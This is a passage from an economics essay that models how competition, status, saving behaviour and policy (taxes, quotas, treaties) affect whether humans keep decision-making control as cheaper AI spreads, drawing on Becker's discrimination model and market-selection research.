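If demand concentrated on a few celebrated advisers, human control over decisions would suffer more than human incomes, because celebrated advisers have no more hours than anyone else. At a few hundred clients each, a hundred of them could serve only a hundredth as many people as ten thousand ordinary advisers, however much they charged. The most likely way for them to serve more would be to lend their names to an AI.

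### Deciding and serving

A stable share of spending on humans preserves human control only if buyers get status from having a human make the decision. They may get it just from having a human attend to them. Veblen's rich got status from giving their servants orders, and the servants decided very little.

Imas's doctor, who only delivers the diagnosis, fits this pattern. Patients might pay more to hear it from him even if he had no influence on it. People in the art experiments also valued the fact that a person had made the print, and neither group was submitting to anyone's judgment.

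Rich companies already pay for private arbitrators with distinguished careers, and if AI ran the courts, a hearing before a retired supreme court judge might be a mark of status. But Imas and Madarász's third experiment suggests that this status would depend on other people wanting a human too, because excluding people raised offers only when those left out wanted the good at least as much as the bidders did. Suppose Ana would pay $50 extra for a human adviser, a neighbour who can't get one would pay $250 extra, and α is 0.5. The neighbour's envy adds half of the $200 difference to Ana's premium, raising it to $150. If AI advice gets so good that the neighbour stops wanting a human, Ana's premium goes back to $50.

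A status motive therefore depends on other people continuing to want human decisions without getting them. It would weaken if most people came to prefer AI or if the law gave everyone a human judge. At best, it would preserve human decisions as a privilege of the rich, without helping defendants who can't pay.

An experiment could test whether status comes from having a human make the decision or from being served by one. Researchers could sell the same medical consultation in three versions: a human doctor decides and explains, an AI decides and a human explains, or an AI does both. Half of the buyers would learn that other people who wanted a human had been refused at random. If learning this raised buyers' offers for the second version as much as for the first, the status would come from the human service and would do little to keep the decision human.

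The status people gain from making decisions may do more to preserve human control than the status clients gain from having a human decide for them. Only one person can be chief justice, and people compete hard for such positions, sometimes at great expense. The owners of sports teams and newspapers in Trammell's list accept lower returns to be in charge. Someone who would pay $10,000 a year to chair a charity's grants committee costs the charity less than a free AI, so R is below 1 as long as the two choose equally good grants. This is the same effect as the adviser's falling reservation wage, but here the wage is below zero.

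Even if an AI's choices became ten times better, a charity's chair who enjoys the status of choosing would have no more reason to hand over the decisions, because the charity's beneficiaries would bear the loss. But she may care more about the title than about the choices. In that case she could approve a list that the AI drew up and still have her name on the letterhead and her seat at the head of the table.

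## What competition does to those who pay for human control

The charity's chair can keep choosing grants badly because the people this hurts can't take their business elsewhere. An insurer that keeps human claim reviewers is less secure because its customers can switch to a cheaper company. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to reach decision-makers at every level, and say that those who resist it "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." How far this is true depends on whether a customer, an owner, a manager spending the shareholders' money, or a state pays for the human.

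### Employers and customers in Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker worked out the basic arithmetic of paying to choose who does a job in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which examines what competition does to racial prejudice. Wanting a human to decide is not morally comparable to prejudice, and only the arithmetic carries over. Becker's encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* measures the strength of a prejudice by how much money someone will give up to satisfy it, and a control premium is measured the same way.

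In Becker's model, an employer who dislikes a group of workers acts as if their wage W were W(1+d), so he hires equally skilled people from another group at higher pay. Similarly, an employer who prefers human control acts as if the AI's price P were P(1+π). Both employers still pay the actual price of whatever they choose.

Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers and have the same costs except for reviewing claims. One has an AI review each claim for $5, and the other pays a human $50 because its owner wants a person to do it. If the first insurer makes a profit of $40 per claim at the market price, the second loses $5. With a million claims a year, the owner has to find $5 million a year elsewhere. Her losses grow if new firms that use AI enter the market and push the price down. The Open University describes non-discriminating firms doing the same in Becker's model.

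The average employer's preference for human decision-makers matters little here. Becker points out that strong average prejudice against a group can have a negligible effect if a few unprejudiced employers can hire everyone in it. Those employers could hire only so many people, but an insurer that uses AI reviewers can expand by buying more computing, so one firm with no preference for human reviewers might be enough to serve the whole market.

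The result changes if the customers are the ones who want a human. If they will pay $45 more for a policy with human review, the second insurer covers its costs, and a rival with an AI can't win them over by charging less. *Discrimination, Taste For* makes the same point about prejudiced customers, whose tastes survive competition for as long as they are willing to pay. Employees who dislike taking orders from an AI may also ask for higher wages at firms where one is in charge, which gives firms with human managers a cost advantage until AI replaces the staff as well.

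### Owners who enjoy having people in charge

Discrimination survived in competitive economies, which was a well-known difficulty for Becker's model. Goldberg's *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials* (1982) showed that the outcome changes if employers favour one group instead of disliking the other. Salamanca and Feld's *A Short Note on Discrimination and Favoritism in the Labor Market* (2016) let firms have both motives and applied a buy-out test, in which a firm disappears if somebody else would pay more for it than it is worth to its owner.

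Suppose a company would earn $1 million a year with AI managers and $800,000 with human ones. One owner values having people run it at $300,000 a year, so the company is worth $1.1 million a year to her, and a buyer who would put in AI managers can't offer enough. Another owner gets no pleasure from human managers, but having AI ones would bother him as much as losing $300,000 a year. He also keeps the humans, since AI managers would leave him the equivalent of $700,000. But the company is worth only $800,000 a year to him, so he will sell to a buyer who offers the equivalent of $900,000 a year.

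The two kinds of owner behave identically while they own their companies and would show the same control premium in an experiment, but of the two, only the first would refuse a takeover offer. A third kind, who cares that people run this particular company whoever owns it, would also refuse to sell.

Salamanca and Feld add the condition that the favouring firm must still make a profit. The insurer that loses $5 per claim does not meet it, however much its owner enjoys employing people. A large enough gain from AI would also outweigh enjoyment worth a fixed amount. If AI managers could raise the company's earnings to $10 million, the first owner would install them herself.

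### How quickly wealth shifts

An owner who survives every takeover offer can still become insignificant, because a company that earns less has less to reinvest. Suppose that delegators, people whose money AI systems manage, earn a return of r a year. Control-keepers insist on human management and earn δ less. If both groups spend the same fraction s of their wealth each year, then

delegators' wealth = D0 · e^((r − s)t)

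control-keepers' wealth = K0 · e^((r − δ − s)t).

Dividing the second by the first, r and s cancel:

relative wealth = (K0 / D0) · e^(−δt).

The table gives the factor e^(−δt), the part of their initial relative wealth that control-keepers still have.

| Yearly cost of control (δ) | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 2 points | 61% | 37% | 14% |
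| 10 points | 8% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

Ben, who refuses to use an AI, starts with 2 percent of the wealth in his market, and Carla starts with 98 percent. If his human adviser costs him 2 percentage points of return a year, his share falls to about 0.7 percent after 50 years. At 10 points a year, it falls to about 0.01 percent.

The sacrifice share φ gives a rough idea of δ, since someone who gives up a fraction φ of a return r loses φr percentage points. At the 8 to 15 percent from the quiz experiment, people who keep control would lose 0.4 to 0.75 points on a 5 percent return and retain 69 to 82 percent of their relative wealth after 50 years. If AI raised returns to 30 percent, the same preference would cost them 2.4 to 4.5 points and leave them with only 11 to 30 percent.

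People with a fixed sacrifice share would eventually let AI manage their money as it got better. Those who give human control absolute priority never would, so they lose the most. If human managers keep earning 5 percent a year while AI managers earn 30, δ is 25 points, and after 50 years these people have about four millionths of their original relative wealth. Humans still make all their decisions, but the human share of decisions, weighted by wealth, is close to zero. They needn't be poor, since someone who earns 5 percent and spends 3 percent of her wealth each year gets steadily richer. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment.

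The arithmetic applies only when control lowers the return on wealth. Even if the AI is free, choosing a human costs Ana at most her $240 fee, which is 0.24% of her $100,000 and would be 0.0024% of a $10 million fortune. She can also invest her savings in companies run by AI, earn the full return, and pay for a human doctor by spending less on holidays, which makes her δ zero. Competition among investors therefore does a great deal of harm to people who want humans in charge of capital, but little to people who want human doctors.

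### Patience and curvature

Control-keepers could make up for lower returns by saving more. In the standard economic account of saving, a person's spending grows each year by

(return − ρ) / γ,

where ρ is her impatience, the yearly rate at which she discounts future wellbeing, and γ is the curvature from the income formulas. With constant returns, her wealth grows at the same rate. If both groups have the same γ, control-keepers hold their share only if

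ρ(control-keepers) ≤ ρ(delegators) − δ.

To keep pace with people who delegate decisions to AI, people who pay for human control must discount the future at a lower rate, by at least the full cost of control. If delegators discount the future at 2 percent a year, a control cost of 2 percentage points a year requires those who keep control not to discount it at all. Some churches and university endowments may come near that. A cost of 10 points would require a discount rate of minus 8 percent, which means caring more about wellbeing next year than about wellbeing now.

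People's wish for human control grows with income only when γ is above 1, but a high γ also makes them less willing to postpone spending in order to become much richer, which makes competition harder for them. The table compares several people who keep human control with a delegator who earns 7 percent and has a ρ of 2 percent and a γ of 1, so the delegator's wealth grows by 5 percent a year.

| Control-keeper | Yearly growth | Relative wealth kept after 50 years |
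|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, ρ = 2%, control costs 2 points | 3% | 37% |
| γ = 1, ρ = 0%, control costs 2 points | 5% | 100% |
| γ = 2, ρ = 2%, control costs nothing | 2.5% | 29% |
| γ = 2, ρ = 2%, control costs 2 points | 1.5% | 17% |

The person in the third row pays nothing for control but still falls behind the delegator because she saves less. She could become rich enough to turn down any fortune an AI offered her, but own only a small part of the economy by then.

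### The debate about market selection

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether markets drive out people who don't pursue profit. Armen Alchian (1950) reasoned that firms only need to do better than their actual rivals, just as in a race "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the ..." On this view, firms that all keep human managers are safe until one of them stops. Milton Friedman (1953) went further and argued that natural selection lets economists treat surviving firms as if they maximised profits.

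*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews attempts to make this precise. In one model, by Winter and later by Nelson and Winter, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so the most profitable ones come to dominate. The derivation of e^(−δt) describes the same process for people. But Nelson and Winter's version holds prices fixed. Blume and Easley found in earlier work that if prices respond to what firms do, the ranking of firms by profit can keep changing, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

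For investors, Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among people who are equally patient, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, generalised this to efficient allocations, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. There, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. In *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) they combine the two in a survival index, which in the notation used here is

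−ρ − I.

Each person has an index of −ρ − I, where ρ is their impatience and I measures how far their beliefs are from the true probabilities. Anyone whose index is below the highest one vanishes. A control cost δ lowers a person's return in every period, so it acts like extra impatience and reduces their index to −ρ − δ − I.

This lets us compare the cost of control with the cost of bad judgment. Someone who thinks a fair coin comes up heads 60 percent of the time, and bets on it once a year, has an I of about 0.02. In the long run, her mistake reduces her wealth as much as a control cost of 2 points would. If AI systems made errors of that size and human managers did not, control-keepers could keep up with their competitors.

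Owners who pay for human control might also survive if human management prevented disasters. Dutta and Radner (1999), whom Blume and Easley discuss, showed that firms which maximise expected profits don't maximise their chance of surviving, because they pay out so much to their owners that a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. Suppose an AI-managed firm earns 2 points more in normal years but has a 4 percent chance each year of losing half its capital. That risk lowers its long-run growth by about 2.8 points, so the human-managed firm would grow faster over time. But an owner who keeps humans for this reason wants safety, and would no longer have that reason if the AI became equally safe.

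Selection among investors can also fail for other reasons. Proofs that it works mostly assume complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, over-optimistic investors can push asset prices so high that sensible ones prefer to spend now, save too little and vanish. This would help control-keepers only if they were the ones who saved more. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) found that accurate forecasters reliably win if either total resources or relative risk aversion (γ here) is bounded, but the result does not extend much further.

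Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, allows for growth and finds that survival depends on the curvature of utility as well as patience and beliefs. He also finds that selection is extremely slow and that slight differences in preferences can reverse it. This slowness helps control-keepers only when δ is small, since at 10 points a year they lose nine tenths of their relative wealth in 23 years.

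### Who gets displaced

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual change, such as Kulveit and colleagues', assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument against percentage premiums does need continued progress, but people who pay for human control can be displaced without it. If AI stopped improving tomorrow with a permanent lead of 2 points a year, their share of wealth would keep shrinking at the same rate, and an insurer whose costs were $45 too high would still lose money on every claim.

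Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing about competitive industries. They expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind as AI gets better at choosing investments, suppliers and prices. They also describe how people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, and firms stop paying for that training. Human decision-makers would then become scarcer and worse, raising δ for everyone who keeps humans in charge. But they don't estimate how quickly any of this would happen, and several kinds of resister have some protection.

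Market power can give a firm the means to pay for human control. Becker thought that discriminating employers could last indefinitely where firms face little competition, according to an article by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999). Similarly, a monopoly insurer that could earn $100 per claim with AI reviewers could pay for human reviewers and still earn $55. Its owner might not want to, though, because having a monopoly doesn't give her a reason to prefer human reviewers.

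*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) offers one possible reason. In its model, firms that replace workers with AI also destroy some of the spending that all firms depend on, and each firm ignores the part of this loss that falls on others. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $10 but costs its industry $30 in lost sales, shared equally. With two firms, each bears $15 of the loss, so neither automates. With ten firms, each bears $3, so they all automate and all end up worse off. In the model, the problem is therefore worst in fragmented industries, not among dominant technology firms. The model covers only one sector, one period and identical firms. It also concerns jobs, so it applies to control only where replacing human decision-makers reduces customers' spending.

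Concentrated ownership protects human control if the owner wants it. *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006) offers some evidence that owners pay for a related kind of control, keeping the top job in the family. Firms whose new chief executive was related to the previous one, a founder or a large shareholder had lower operating profits and lower market-to-book ratios than firms that promoted someone unrelated. The findings don't show how many of these firms survived, and a family that wants to keep the top job may not want to keep humans in other decision-making roles.

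In a company with many small shareholders, a manager who keeps people in charge is spending the shareholders' money. Investors who care only about returns can dismiss her or sell to a buyer who will. But managers usually decide whether AI should replace managers, so where shareholders don't watch closely, human control may last longer than any owner would want.

Competition between firms threatens customers' preferences the least. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, so in principle consumers could keep much decision-making in human hands. But customers rarely see who makes a firm's decisions, and labels made no clear difference in the market for computer games. Most consumers also get their money from work, so if wages shrink as a share of income, human control depends on the preferences of people who own capital.

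Competition between AI systems wouldn't restore the demand for people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs that need human cooperation and bid against each other for it until people receive all the value their help adds. If an AI working alone produced 60 percent of what it could produce with human help, people could get up to 40 percent of the combined output. If it produced 99 percent alone, they could get at most 1 percent, however many AIs were bidding.

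Unlike a firm, a state can't be bought out, and it doesn't go bankrupt and vanish if it falls behind. After 50 years, a country that grew 2 points a year more slowly than its rivals would be 37 percent of its former size relative to them, but its people might still be much richer than now. Rivalry between states has also often favoured including citizens, because states relied on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the investment in education this required helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. If AI did the work and the fighting, rivalry would no longer reward states for depending on their citizens.

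How much a state risks therefore depends on which decisions it reserves for humans. It could lose a war by keeping humans in military command, but its rivals gain no advantage if it keeps human judges.

### Taxes, quotas and borders

A government could make delegation more expensive for everyone. Under a tax of rate τ on the price of AI decisions, a buyer keeps the human while

R ≤ (1 + π)(1 + τ).

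The tax has the same effect as a larger percentage premium and postpones the switch by ln(1+τ)/g. If the AI's price falls tenfold a year, a 100 percent tax delays the switch by between three and four months, the time the price takes to halve, and a 900 percent tax delays it by a year.

A fixed tax on each decision works better when AI gets cheaper without improving. If the insurers had to pay $50 for each claim an AI reviewed, a human at $50 would never cost more than the AI. A minimum price of $50 for an AI review would have the same effect, because R would be 1 and even a slight preference for humans would be enough to keep them. Becker similarly observed that if the law stops a disfavoured group's wages from falling, employers no longer lose money by discriminating, and so discriminate more. The tax and the minimum price both require officials to count decisions, and a firm could reduce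 its bill by calling a thousand reviews one decision. Neither would stop the switch to AI for decisions where its results keep improving.

Taxes can also act on wealth. Suppose a government each year takes a fraction τ of everyone's wealth and shares it out equally per person, and control-keepers are a fraction n of the population. Their wealth share then stops falling at roughly

n · τ / (τ + δ).

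If people who pay for human control are 10 percent of the population and the tax is 2 percent, they end up with about 5 percent of all wealth when control costs 2 percentage points, and 1.7 percent when it costs 10. The tax keeps a committed minority from losing all its wealth, but if the cost of control, δ, keeps rising, the minority's share will fall towards zero.

A quota, or any other rule that requires a human for certain decisions, applies however cheap AI becomes. If the law says that a person must review every claim, both insurers pay $50, the market price rises by $45, and neither loses its market by complying because the other can't undercut it. Customers pay the increase whether or not they wanted a human. *The AI Layoff Trap* shows why the obligation has to come from outside the firms. Each firm profits from replacing workers whatever the others do, so firms have no reason to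 keep a voluntary promise of restraint.

A rule requiring humans to make specific decisions, such as those on disputed claims, has a predictable cost. A rule requiring humans to make a tenth of all decisions would limit a firm to nine AI decisions for every human one. That limit would cost more as AI became able to do more, and firms would lobby harder to remove it. Becker notes that people who lost business to minorities repeatedly persuaded governments to protect them from "unfair" competition, and human advisers and reviewers would have a similar motive to ask for quotas.

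Foreign competitors can get around a national rule. An insurer abroad could offer the same policy for $45 less, unless the rule applied to everyone who sells insurance in the country, wherever they are based. A rule that broad would protect the home market but not exports, and it wouldn't help a country whose rivals used AI to grow faster or arm themselves better.

An international agreement would have to bind countries that gain by breaking it. If the reasoning about shared losses among firms also applies to states, a few large powers have more reason to restrain themselves than many small ones, since each bears more of the damage. A small country that stayed outside the agreement would take time to become a large part of the world economy. If it started with 1 percent of the world economy and grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest, it would need about 230 years to equal all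 the others combined. With a lead of 10 points it would need about 46 years, or fewer if investors elsewhere moved their capital there.
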